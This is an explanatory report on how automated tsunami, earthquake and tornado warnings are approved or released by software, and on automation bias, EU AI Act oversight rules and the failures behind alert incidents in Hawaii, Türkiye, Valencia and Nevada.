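# Human approval of automated public alerts, and automation bias in emergency forecasting

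## How does a detected hazard become a public alert, and where does a person come in?

A public alert is an official message that tells people in a particular area that a hazard has begun or is about to arrive, and usually what to do about it. Governments send alerts for hazards such as earthquakes, tsunamis, tornadoes, floods and wildfires. Computers now process the instrument readings, detect or forecast the hazard, and often generate the text of the warning. But many warning systems hold the message until an authorised person, the approver, releases it. This release is called the approval step.

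Human approval is required partly because a wrong alert does harm and somebody has to answer for it. How much the approver does varies greatly by hazard, mostly because some hazards allow more time than others. A forecaster may have minutes to study a storm on radar, but an earthquake leaves only seconds to act.

### One tsunami warning, from the sea floor to the phone

If a large earthquake strikes under the sea off Alaska, seismometers register the shaking first. Deep-ocean buoys and coastal gauges measure the water itself, so they detect nothing until a wave reaches them. All of these readings are raw observations. The National Tsunami Warning Center in Palmer, Alaska, one of two centres that the US National Weather Service runs around the clock, uses the seismic readings to estimate the earthquake's location, depth and magnitude. That estimate is already model output and can be wrong.

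Someone must then decide whether to warn the public before anyone knows if there is a tsunami. Under the National Weather Service's *Tsunami Warning Center Operations* (2022), two duty scientists are always available, but they have little to deliberate over in the first minutes. Most initial alerts are based solely on the earthquake's preliminary location, depth and magnitude, because the centre has no other data yet. The scientists quickly apply preset criteria to these values to determine the alert. Those criteria are based on the history of tsunamis on each coast, numerical simulations and the distance to likely source zones. According to *Emergency Alerts* (2023), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, the Weather Service can issue an alert within 5 minutes of an earthquake where seismic instruments are dense, but needs up to 15 where they are sparse.

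The criteria also determine the level of the alert. A watch means people should be ready, an advisory means strong currents and waves dangerous to anyone in or near the water, and a warning means that flooding on land is possible. According to the Washington State Tsunami Program's *United States Tsunami Alerting Analysis* (2026), only a warning sets off phone alerts, broadcast interruptions and sirens. The level therefore determines whether the alert reaches people who are not already following the news.

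The alert area also comes from a list. The Weather Service has divided the Pacific coast at named break points, such as Horse Mountain and Point Conception in California, where alerts begin and end. The message gives places and expected arrival times for people to read, and a short machine-readable code that distinguishes a new warning from a cancellation and a real event from a test. The code sits near the top of the message because truncated codes have turned test messages into false alarms.

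From there the alert travels by several routes at once. To reach phones, the Weather Service sends it to the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), a gateway that the Federal Emergency Management Agency runs. Software there authenticates the message and forwards it to the wireless companies, whose software passes it to cell towers in the alert area. Phones in that area receive a Wireless Emergency Alert, a text of 90 characters on older phones and up to 360 on newer ones, with a special tone and vibration.

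Alerts reach phones by cell broadcast, in which a tower sends the message to every compatible phone in range, much as a radio station reaches every radio tuned to it. The technology site Hackaday pointed out in August 2026 that the sender needs no list of phone numbers and that a phone generally needs no SIM card. Cell broadcast also avoids the congestion that millions of separate text messages would cause, but nobody can tell who received the alert.

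Targeting alerts by tower range is also imprecise. A tower reaches phones well outside the danger zone, and only newer phones can check their position and suppress an alert that does not apply to them. GAO cited industry figures showing that about 60 percent of active US smartphones could do this in early 2022. IPAWS also rejects any alert whose area takes more than 10 polygons (outlines on a map) or 100 coordinates to describe, and a tsunami zone along a ragged coastline usually needs more. The Weather Service was therefore still alerting phones county by county in 2023. It expected a fix by 2025, but the Washington State Tsunami Program still listed better use of polygons among its highest priorities in 2026.

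Radio and television alerts involve more people than phone alerts. Staff at local Weather Forecast Offices receive the alert from the tsunami centre and put it on NOAA Weather Radio, a network of over 1,000 transmitters. Many broadcasters monitor that network and relay the alert through the Emergency Alert System, which interrupts programmes. Some state and local authorities also sound sirens, and local emergency managers have the final say on evacuations. Phone alerts are handled entirely by software once they leave the tsunami centre, so no one can intervene after that point.

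The duty scientists' judgement matters more once gauge data start to arrive. Follow-up messages normally go out every 30 to 60 minutes when the source is nearby. To prepare them, the scientists weigh sea-level data, forecast models and the record of past tsunamis against each other. When the forecast for one region straddles two alert levels, the National Weather Service lets them choose between the two. They must check a forecast of coastal wave heights against at least one gauge before issuing it. The phone alert goes out earlier, with the initial warning, which involves the least human judgement of any of these messages.

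An approver who does not respond cannot hold up an alert indefinitely. If a significant event occurs, the two centres lose contact and Palmer sends no critical message within a preset time limit, the centre in Hawaii issues the alert in Palmer's place.

### Earthquakes: software decides alone

Earthquake early warning leaves no time for any of this. ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) operates in California, Oregon and Washington, detects an earthquake that has already started and tries to get a message out before the shaking arrives. According to USGS, a rupturing fault sends out P-waves, which travel about 3.7 miles per second and generally do not shake the ground hard, followed by S-waves and surface waves, which travel about 2.5 miles per second and do most of the damage. Sensors near the epicentre detect the P-waves, and telecommunications signals travel many times faster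 than any of these waves.

Earthquake warnings leave very little time for human approval. Rowan (2022) writes in *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System and the Federal Role*, a briefing for Congress, that a warning should generally go out within 20 seconds of the start of the earthquake. By then the damaging waves have traveled about 50 miles, and everyone within that distance has already felt them. If an approver took ten seconds to look at a seismogram and press a button, the waves would travel another 25 miles before the alert went out, reaching the people who stood to gain most from a warning.

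So the whole sequence runs as code. USGS's *Phase 1 Technical Implementation Plan* (2025) for extending ShakeAlert to Alaska lays out the design already in use on the West Coast:

1. Three algorithms estimate the earthquake from different evidence. One infers a point of origin and a magnitude from very short stretches of shaking. Another matches the pattern of ground motion to precalculated templates to find the length and direction of the rupture. The last uses satellite positioning to measure how far the ground has moved, which helps with the very largest earthquakes.
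2. An aggregator merges their results into a single estimate.
3. Another module computes how strongly the ground will shake in each place, which gives the area to alert.
4. A "decision module" compares the result with preset thresholds and, if the earthquake meets them, publishes the message.

Phone apps and Android can alert people who could feel even weak shaking from an earthquake of magnitude 4.5 or more. USGS leaves mass delivery to such partners and to IPAWS. The Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* (2025) found that Wireless Emergency Alerts often arrived after the shaking had started, while alerts through phone apps generally took less than five seconds to deliver.

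People still shape the outcome, but only before and after an alert is sent. Beforehand, they choose the thresholds and test every software change on recordings of about 200 earthquakes, synthetic events and samples of noise, then run the changed software for at least two weeks on live test servers. Afterwards, they correct mistakes. The Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad quoted a USGS geophysicist, Yaareb Altaweel, who had seen the on-duty seismologist immediately correct exaggerated magnitudes or depths. In December 2025, ShakeAlert sent an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada that never happened. USGS (2026) later found that the false alert occurred because ShakeAlert's software safeguards had not screened out false sensor readings. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported that USGS quickly cancelled the alert, but it had already gone out.

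### Tornadoes: the forecaster draws the warning

A person does far more in issuing a US tornado warning. A forecaster at a local Weather Service office studies the radar, decides whether a storm warrants a warning, and then builds the warning on screen. North Texas IWT's *Using Warnings to Make Local Decisions* (2023), a set of slides for local officials, describes the steps. The forecaster selects the type of warning, places a dot on the most severe part of the storm, and marks where that part was on an earlier radar image. The software extends the line between the two positions to forecast the storm's path. The forecaster then adjusts the polygon around that path and picks the hazards from a list. The software generates the text, including the towns in the path and the expected times, and the forecaster sends it.

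Drawing the polygon takes much of the skill. Forecasters cannot enlarge it once the warning is out, so they tend to draw it generously when they are unsure how the storm will move or develop. Some people at the edges will then take shelter unnecessarily, but the warning is less likely to leave out someone who needed it. "Approver" doesn't quite describe this forecaster, who composes the alert as well as releasing it.

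### Approving, vetoing and supervising

The phrase "a human in the loop" doesn't specify what the person can do. A useful test is what happens if the person does nothing. If a person must approve each alert, no alert goes out. If a person can veto an alert, it goes out once the time for objecting has passed. If a person only supervises, the alert goes out regardless, and the person can only correct or cancel it afterward.

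ShakeAlert's seismologists supervise the system, whereas a tornado warning goes out only if a forecaster issues it. The tsunami scientists' role is closer to the forecaster's, although preset criteria largely determine their first decision and another centre is ready to take over if they stop communicating. As their operators describe them, none of these systems relies on a person to veto alerts.

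Engineers call such divisions of labour levels of automation. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out the best-known scale in 1978, in a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. In the wording that later researchers usually quote, it has ten levels:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person does it all |
| 2–4 | Offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion |
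| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8–9 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked, or only if it decides to |
| 10 | Acts entirely on its own |

On this scale, approval is level 5, a veto is level 6 and supervision is about level 7. A real warning system needs a separate rating for each stage, because some stages are more automated than others. In a tornado warning, radar and software gather nearly all the observations and write most of the text, but the forecaster decides whether to warn.

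### Counting the errors

A false alert is an alert for a hazard that does not occur. A miss is a hazard that occurs without an alert. Lead time is the interval between the alert and the arrival of the hazard. ShakeAlert's record from October 2019 to September 2023, as the Congressional Research Service reported it, shows how the counts fit together:

| | Earthquake | No earthquake |
|---|---|---|
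| Alert sent | 41 | 0 (false alerts) |
| No alert sent | 12 (misses) | No meaningful count |

The count of zero false alarms is an inference from USGS officials' description of the Nevada alert, in December 2025, as the first of its kind. Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are true, is 41 out of 41, or 100 percent. The probability of detection, the share of hazards that received an alert, is 41 out of 53, or about 77 percent, if all twelve missed earthquakes went without one. ShakeAlert had put seven of the twelve in the wrong place and underestimated the magnitude of the other five.

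These figures deserve some caution, since the totals depend heavily on what counts as an alert. Rowan had already reported 51 by the end of 2021, and The Washington Times (2025) gave more than 170 by December 2025. The zero for false alerts also makes the system look more accurate than it is. Robert de Groot, who leads ShakeAlert's operations team, told KQED that the system had sometimes alerted more people than it should have. Those earthquakes were real, but the alert was effectively false for anyone who felt nothing.

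Lowering a system's warning threshold also reduces missed hazards but increases false alerts. USGS deliberately accepts some of these false alerts with ShakeAlert. The system is meant to warn of potentially damaging shaking, but USGS has it publish messages when the predicted shaking is weaker than that, because otherwise many alerts would arrive too late.

Tornado warnings show the same tension. The Weather Service judges them against targets for probability of detection, lead time and the false alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings that no tornado follows. This ratio is 1 minus PPV, so if 70 percent of warnings are false, PPV is 30 percent. Forecasters call PPV the "success ratio", as Brooks, Calhoun and Sandmæl do in a study of the 2018 warnings. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General found in its *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's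 National Weather Service* (2025) that the service had met its false-alarm target in 9 of the last 12 years but had consistently fallen short on detection and lead time. Sherburn, Nagele and Treadway (2024), in *Warning Performance Analytics through the Lens of a Tornado's Lifecycle*, add that the measures don't reflect a tornado's strength, so a missed weak tornado over farmland counts the same as a missed violent one in a town.

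An approver is supposed to improve these numbers but can also make them worse. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output and give too little weight to evidence against it. It leads to a commission error when a person acts on wrong automated advice, such as by releasing an earthquake alert when the seismograms show only noise. It leads to an omission error when a person fails to act on a problem because the automation did not flag it, such as when a forecaster overlooks a dangerous storm that set off no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject or discount automated advice that would have improved the decision. For example, an approver might hold back a sound tsunami warning because the last two were false alarms.

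## Why do some warning systems require a named person to approve an alert?

Rules on public alerts seldom require one particular person to approve them. Most give the power to an agency or public office, and whoever is on duty uses it. Agencies that want a person to approve alerts argue that people catch machine errors, know the area, have the legal power to act, can answer for the outcome and keep the public's trust. Some of these are good reasons for a person to check each alert. Others justify only making a public body responsible for the system, which could still send alerts automatically.

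### Who may send an alert

In the United States, only an "alerting authority" can send messages through the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS), which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs. FEMA's *Alerting Authorities* defines an alerting authority as a jurisdiction. A person called the "alert originator" composes and issues the alert, following the jurisdiction's own plans, policies and procedures. Each jurisdiction therefore seems able to decide whether the originator can act alone or needs a supervisor's consent. FEMA counts more than 1,600 alerting authorities in *Alerting Authorities* and more than 1,800 in *Integrated Public Alert & Warning System*, and neither page has a date.

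The National Weather Service also gives the authority for tsunami alerts to its two centres, not to individual scientists. The centre in Palmer is the US authority for the coasts of every state except Hawaii, and it issues alerts for Canada as well. For most other countries, the Hawaii centre's messages are only advice to "designated national authorities", who decide whether to warn their own public. (Anyone can read the messages on the centre's website in the meantime, so this division is less tidy in practice than on paper.)

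Japan comes closer to having a designated approver. Under its Basic Act on Disaster Management, the mayor of each municipality issues evacuation orders, or the prefectural governor does if the municipality can no longer function. Another law reserves weather and tsunami warnings for the Japan Meteorological Agency. Residents can therefore know in advance who will decide whether to order an evacuation. However, the duty belongs to the office of mayor rather than to a named person, so it passes to each new mayor.

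Giving an office the power to approve alerts is practical because a named person may be asleep or on a plane when the river rises. But if an alert goes out late, investigators have to work out who was on duty, what that person knew, and whether anyone else could have acted.

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather, climate and water, is mostly concerned with institutions too. In a call to governments, companies and researchers, WMO (2025) stressed the "single official and authoritative voice" of national weather and water services, and said that AI must complement existing forecasting methods. WMO's *Artificial intelligence* adds that human experts remain responsible for evaluating AI outputs, interpreting uncertainty and considering who is vulnerable locally. It doesn't specify whether they must review each output before publication. A weather service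 that tested a model thoroughly, chose its thresholds and then let it publish alerts automatically could reasonably claim to have done what WMO asks.

### Catching errors and knowing the area

The most obvious reason to require approval is that models make mistakes. WMO warns that AI models may perform less well where observations are sparse, during rare events, and in conditions unlike those in their training data, and that some outputs may be physically inconsistent. Poor performance during rare events is a problem for public warnings because the hazards that most need a warning are often rare. A joint report by WMO, the UN's disaster-risk and telecommunications agencies and the Red Cross federation calls for human oversight of safety-critical decisions, according to *Leveraging AI to enhance multi-hazard early warning systems*, a summary by the German disaster-reduction committee (DKKV).

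A person can catch a model's mistake only if they have other evidence to compare it with and enough time to look. A tornado forecaster usually has both, and may notice from the radar images that an automated detection doesn't fit the structure of the storm. Tsunami scientists have much less evidence in the first minutes after an earthquake. They might spot an absurd magnitude, but they can't determine from a correct one whether the sea floor moved enough to raise a wave.

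ShakeAlert's false alert in Nevada is a harder case. A seismologist with a minute to spare might well have recognised the false sensor readings, but the same check would have delayed every genuine alert. Engineers can improve the software's own safeguards without that delay. Whether an approval step is justified therefore depends not only on the errors a person could catch, but also on the harm from delaying genuine alerts and whether a better automatic check could catch the same errors.

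One argument for human approval is that the approver knows local facts the model has no data on. They may know that a particular underpass floods first, that a campsite is full this weekend, or that one river gauge tends to stick. *AI in Disaster Resilience* (2026), a speech by WMO Secretary-General Celeste Saulo, gives the understanding of local risks as one reason people trust official warnings.

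How far local knowledge justifies an approval step depends on where the approver works. The centre in Palmer covers the coast from Attu, at the far end of the Aleutian Islands, down to California, and from Brownsville in Texas up to Labrador. Its scientists can't know every harbour there. US tsunami warnings use local knowledge in other ways. State and territory officials help to agree the warning procedures in advance, through a joint programme with the federal agencies, and local officials decide whether to evacuate after the alert goes out. If local knowledge matters, that is a reason to give local people a decision of their own, but it does little to justify holding the alert until someone in another state approves it.

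### Legal power, answerability and trust

An evacuation order can close businesses, empty hospitals and put thousands of people on the roads at night. Governments generally want an official with legal authority to make that decision. The National Weather Service accordingly leaves evacuating low ground, closing beaches and clearing harbours to local officials, although its own warning may prompt these actions.

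An agency can have legal authority over warnings without a person approving each one. The Japan Meteorological Agency is responsible for Japan's earthquake early warnings, but its computers issue them without staff approval, much as ShakeAlert does on the US West Coast. In both cases, the agency exercises its authority when it builds the system and chooses the thresholds.

Evacuation seems to be a different kind of decision, at least to most emergency managers, because it involves more than whether the hazard is real.

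Before ordering an evacuation, a mayor has to weigh the risk of flooding against the danger of moving frail patients at night, and a forecast of water levels isn't enough to make that decision. This is a better argument for human approval than the possibility of a faulty model, because it would still hold if the forecast were perfect.

When the public wants someone to answer for an alert, it may want an explanation, a correction, or a person to punish. USGS explained and corrected the Nevada alert even though nobody had approved it. Punishment is harder without an individual who had a choice, such as the former regional officials who face a criminal case over the late phone alert in Valencia's 2024 floods. Supporters of approval also hope that people will check a decision more carefully if they expect to answer for it, which psychologists have tested in experiments.

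The argument from trust is that people hesitate when official sources disagree, so one recognised body should issue the warnings. Saulo said in her speech that people trust official warnings because the institutions behind them understand local risks, communicate uncertainty responsibly and remain accountable. That is plausible, but she offered no evidence for it, and WMO's members are the national services whose position she was defending. Having one body issue the warnings also doesn't require a person to approve each one, and an agency whose staff approve every warning can still contradict a neighbouring county.

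### Automation bias in EU law

The European Union's AI Act has unusually specific rules about what a human overseer must be able to do. They apply to "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category with its own list of uses. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply such a system in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

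- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a person's decision;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt.

The Act has no matching duty for algorithm aversion, so a provider needn't warn an approver about the danger of ignoring good advice.

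Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise how the legislature handled automation bias. It is the only cognitive bias mentioned in the Act, and they find no explanation for this in the legislative history. They also note that the duty falls mainly on the company that provides the system, while much of the bias comes from the conditions in which people use it. A provider can't stop an agency from giving one tired person forty alerts an hour to approve. The provider also only has to enable awareness of the bias, which is much easier than showing that overseers catch errors.

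People who trust automation more are less likely to notice when it fails, and people tend to trust accurate systems. A more accurate system can therefore be harder to supervise. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this problem and criticizes Article 14 of the Act for not addressing it.

Article 14 sets a much stricter rule for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Article 14 contains no comparable rule for public alerts.

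### Is a hazard-warning model high-risk?

An AI system that only forecasts hazards or warns the public is probably not high-risk under the EU AI Act. A system can be high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives medical devices, toys and lifts as examples, and a flood model running on a weather service's computers is not much like any of them. Otherwise, a system can be high-risk only if its intended use appears in Annex III.

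*Annex III* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, doesn't list public warning, but two entries come close. One covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The other covers systems that evaluate emergency calls, dispatch emergency first responders or set their priorities.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) takes up forecasting directly. A system that predicts where responders will be needed is high-risk only if its provider specifically intends it to decide when or where to send them. Further examples, in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, follow a similar line for infrastructure:

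| AI system | High-risk? | Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors weather and seismic activity for early signs of disaster | No | It has no link to dispatching responders |
| Predicts a wildfire's spread and triggers dispatch or recommends where to send staff | Yes | It has a decisive role in sending responders |
| Interprets flood or wildfire risk to help position crews in advance | Exempt | Its task is preparatory, and analysts and a commander confirm the assessment |
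| Links live water levels to lock management for road traffic | Yes | It directly protects road infrastructure |
| Warns electricity grid operators of a likely outage | No | It is a precaution, and the grid can run safely without it |

A model that alerts residents but doesn't dispatch fire engines seems to belong in the first row. The same model could become high-risk if the agency also used it to dispatch crews. The Commission says that first response services may include organisations that carry out evacuations, so software used to decide when to send evacuation teams might also count as high-risk.

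All of this relies on the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), which states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

Having an approver makes little difference to whether a system is classified as high-risk. The European Commission says that requiring human involvement is not enough to take a system out of that category. The wildfire system in the table is high-risk even though it supports staff decisions rather than replacing them. At most, human involvement can help show that a system's task is narrow or preparatory, as with the tool for positioning crews. These two examples are similar, and the difference in their classification seems to depend on how close the software comes to recommending a particular deployment.

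For systems that do qualify under Annex III, the duties, including Article 14, apply from 2 December 2027. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Legal 500, the new date is fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. Systems already in use by then are generally covered only if their design changes significantly, although the Act has a separate provision for systems that public authorities use.

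### The moral crumple zone

Someone who approves an alert may be blamed for the failures of a system they barely control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the moral and legal responsibility, which protects the technology.

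One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a control room light led the operators to think it had closed. The light only showed that the control system had signaled the valve to close. The operators then cut back the cooling water, which made the accident worse. Many accounts blamed them, although the plant's designers had never given them a direct reading of the valve's position.

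The tsunami scientists could be in much the same position, since they apply criteria that other people chose. If people evacuate a coastline and no wave comes, the obvious person to blame is whoever sent the warning. But that person could have avoided the false alarm only by departing from the criteria, and would have been in far worse trouble if they had withheld the warning and a wave had arrived.

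Supporters of approval can reply that Elish objects to holding people responsible for what they don't control, and that an agency can fix this without removing the person. A tornado forecaster has enough control to bear a fair share of the responsibility. Where the person has little control, the agency can take the responsibility itself. Rules that give authority to a centre help with this, as do written criteria, because scientists can prove they followed them. Even with these protections, a newspaper could still publish the scientist's name.

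They can also reply that removing the approver may leave nobody who feels obliged to explain a failure. The Nevada alert is some evidence against this, since USGS did explain it. But USGS is a public agency with a scientific reputation to protect, and a private vendor might be less forthcoming.

### Oversight as an excuse for a flawed tool

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, objects more broadly to requiring human oversight. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* surveys 41 such policies and finds that they rely on people for tasks that the evidence suggests they do badly, such as judging when to override a prediction. Green argues that the policies also do harm by making flawed tools look acceptable. An agency can answer any complaint about a tool's accuracy by saying that a person makes the final decision. When the tool fails, the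 blame shifts from the officials who bought it to the employee who used it.

Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economics institute in Germany, makes a similar point in the privacy association IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*: "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea." The Commission's tool for positioning crews is arguably an example of this in law. The high-risk duties do not apply to it, partly because analysts and a commander will confirm its assessment, but nobody has to show that they would notice an error.

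Defenders of the AI Act can fairly answer some of this criticism. Article 14 is meant to deal with risks that persist after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, so oversight doesn't excuse an inaccurate system. Hazard warning also differs from many of the government decisions that worry Green. If a court keeps someone in jail because an algorithm rated them dangerous, nobody finds out what they would have done if released. But the Weather Service can check whether a tornado occurred and count its false alarms and misses each year. When anyone can check that record, it is harder to use human approval to cover for a bad tool. This works less well for large tsunamis, which are so rare that a flawed system could go decades without a serious test.

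Green wants an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before it adopts the tool. He doesn't propose simply removing the person. Weather services already accept part of this. WMO calls rigorous verification essential before AI products enter operational use, and its expert bodies are working out how to compare the skill, physical consistency and robustness of forecasting systems. Those comparisons test the model, but Green's proposal would also require the agency to test the model and the approver together, measuring how often the approver stops a bad alert and how often they delay a good one.

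## What has gone wrong with an approver, and without one?

Agencies rarely publish figures on how often their approvers stop bad alerts or delay good ones. Most of the evidence comes from alerts that failed badly enough for someone to investigate. Across the six cases below, both software and people gave false or misdirected warnings, and both failed to warn people in real danger.

| Incident | Who or what released the alert | What went wrong |
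|---|---|---|
| Hawaii, January 2018 | A warning officer | A false missile alert stood for 38 minutes |
| Türkiye, February 2023 | Google's software | Almost nobody near the earthquake received the strongest alert |
| Valencia, October 2024 | Regional officials | The phone alert came after the flood had reached many of its victims |
| Los Angeles County, January 2025 | County staff, using a vendor's software | An evacuation warning for one fire went to the whole county |
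| Kerr County, Texas, July 2025 | The sheriff's office, once a supervisor agreed | A request for an alert had to wait while the river rose |
| Nevada, December 2025 | ShakeAlert's software | The alert was for an earthquake that never happened |

### A false earthquake from five bad readings

ShakeAlert published its false alert at 8:07:09 a.m. on 4 December 2025. The automatic summary from ShakeAlert (2025) gives a magnitude of 5.9 and a location 14 miles east of Carson City. ShakeAlert predicted that shaking would reach Carson City in about 7 seconds, Reno in 12 and South Lake Tahoe in 15, so a seismologist had no time to check the alert. Phones as far away as San Francisco received it. When the software compiled its summary five minutes later, it still had no confirmed location from the national seismic network to compare with its own.

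USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traced the alert to five seismic stations near the California-Nevada border. Three produced false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and ShakeAlert's processing centres. The seismometer at the fourth malfunctioned. The fifth stood in a built-up area and picked up local noise. Stations in such areas often pick up noise, but it is rarely strong enough to cause concern.

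Comparing several stations is a good defence against a single broken instrument, because a real earthquake of that size should shake all the instruments around it, but it works much less well when the stations share a fault. Three of the five readings came through the same faulty communications, so the software had much less independent evidence than five separate readings would normally provide.

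Angie Lux, a scientist at the Berkeley laboratory that helps run ShakeAlert, said in The New York Times' *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (2025) that the system should have discarded the bad data. USGS's account doesn't identify which software safeguards failed or why. The failed safeguards seem more worrying than the broken equipment, since equipment often breaks. The *California Earthquake Early Warning Business Plan Update* (2026) from Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, reports that about 30 percent of field stations need maintenance in an average month, ranging from software updates to replacing severed cables.

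After the alert, operators temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations from ShakeAlert. In mid-January 2026, USGS was still trying to change how the software recognises and processes false triggers without slowing the alerts. One night in March, the agency's automated detection system reported at least six earthquakes in Northern California that hadn't happened, according to SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026). Their magnitudes ranged from 3.2 to 3.8, too low for a public alert, and no phone alarms sounded. Nothing links these reports to the problem in Nevada, so they don't show that the repairs failed.

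The Nevada alert also led to a political dispute. Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues (2025), five Democratic members of Congress from California, wrote to USGS asking why several stations would report shaking when there was none, and how ShakeAlert validates unusual readings before it alerts the public. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said the error drew attention to the Trump administration's cuts to federal agencies. The Interior Department, which oversees USGS, called the cause "purely technical". The January findings describe faults in equipment and software but don't mention staffing, so they don't show whether the cuts contributed.

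### How often ShakeAlert is right

The Nevada alert was the first of its kind to go out, Robert de Groot of USGS said in KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’*. But the software had falsely detected an earthquake before. In *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system*, Lux, Smith and colleagues (2024) checked the system's results from October 2019 to September 2023 against the USGS earthquake catalogue. Of the 95 events ShakeAlert created with an estimated magnitude of at least 4.5, 94 came from real earthquakes and one was false.

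Measured that way, its PPV was 94 out of 95, or about 99 percent. Under ShakeAlert's own, stricter definition, an event is false if the catalogue has no earthquake within 100 kilometres and 30 seconds of it. Seven events were false by that definition, which lowers the PPV to 88 out of 95, or about 93 percent. Six of the seven were real earthquakes that the software had mislocated, mostly at the edges of the seismic network.

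The study also counted seven earthquakes as missed, three because the software misplaced them by more than 100 kilometres and four because it produced no solution. These totals are hard to reconcile with the Congressional Research Service's 41 alerts and 12 misses. This may be partly because the software can create an event without anyone receiving an alert, for example when all the predicted shaking is at sea. The one false event may not have triggered any phone alerts either, which would fit what de Groot said.

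By June 2026, the MyShake app had delivered 6.8 million alerts for 194 earthquakes, according to *California’s earthquake warning system notified over one million people*, a California state press release on EIN Presswire. One wholly false alert alongside 194 real earthquakes is a good record, even counting the alerts that reached too many people.

The earthquake that prompted that press release set off an alert of that kind. It struck near Willits in Northern California with a magnitude of 5.6, but ShakeAlert at first estimated it to be larger, so the alert area stretched into Nevada and included Reno, more than 180 miles away (Palma, 2026, *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans*). California counted the alert as a success. Christie Rowe, who directs the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, said she would rather get an alert and feel nothing than miss one that mattered.

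Cal OES estimates that about 70 percent of false and missed alerts come from the Mendocino Triple Junction, a seismically active area off the Northern California coast. The nearest instruments are on land, so the software has to estimate these earthquakes from a distance and from one side. An approver looking at the same readings would have the same problem. California is paying for research on using undersea fibre-optic cables as sensors.

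### An earthquake the software took for a small one

Before dawn on 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck southern Türkiye near the Syrian border. Google's Android Earthquake Alerts, which uses phones' motion sensors to detect shaking, detected the earthquake but estimated its magnitude at only 4.9, according to Thubron, in *Google admits Android alert failure during 2023 Turkey earthquake*. Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, an earthquake of 7.8 releases more than 20,000 times as much energy as one of 4.9.

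The estimate mattered because Google sends two levels of alert. "Take Action" is meant to wake people and make them seek safety at once, while "Be Aware" is a quieter notice for light shaking. BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that about 10 million people were within 98 miles of the epicentre and could have received the stronger alert, with up to 35 seconds of warning. Google sent 469 "Take Action" alerts. About half a million people got the weaker notice, which Eastern Eye's *Google apologises after earthquake alert failure* notes would not have woken anyone asleep. More than 55,000 people died in the earthquake and the second large one nine hours later, and nobody can say how many of them a few seconds' warning would have saved.

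The public account of the cause comes from Google, not an official inquiry. The company first told the BBC that the system had "performed well", and acknowledged the failure only in 2025, after its engineers had simulated the earthquake again and updated the algorithm. Google also said that all early warning systems struggle with tuning their algorithms, according to Android Authority, and ShakeAlert's misjudged magnitudes support this. But Google took more than two years to correct its account, while USGS published its main findings on the Nevada alert, a far less serious failure, within six weeks. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) noted that, with Android alerts, a private company decides whether to warn people, not the civil protection authorities.

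The system has done better since. When a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck off Marmara Ereğlisi, in north-western Türkiye, in 2025, the system detected it in 5.31 seconds and alerted more than 16 million people. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports a median warning of 56 seconds before weak shaking and a precision, or PPV, of 99 percent. Its lead author is a Google engineer who helped build the system, so an independent check would be welcome. The earthquake was also much smaller than the one in 2023, so this result doesn't show that the software would now recognise another magnitude 7.8 earthquake in time.

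An approver probably could not have helped in 2023. They would have seen a routine notice about a moderate earthquake, with nothing obviously wrong in it. To raise the alert level, they would have needed separate seismometer readings and time to study them, but the people they were trying to warn had 35 seconds at most.

### Why approvers have no comparable record

ShakeAlert's software logs every event it creates, so researchers can compare those events with a catalogue of real earthquakes and count the errors. No comparable record exists for approvers. If a duty officer sees that a draft warning came from a stuck gauge and deletes it, the public never hears about it, and the agency may have no record beyond a line in a shift log.

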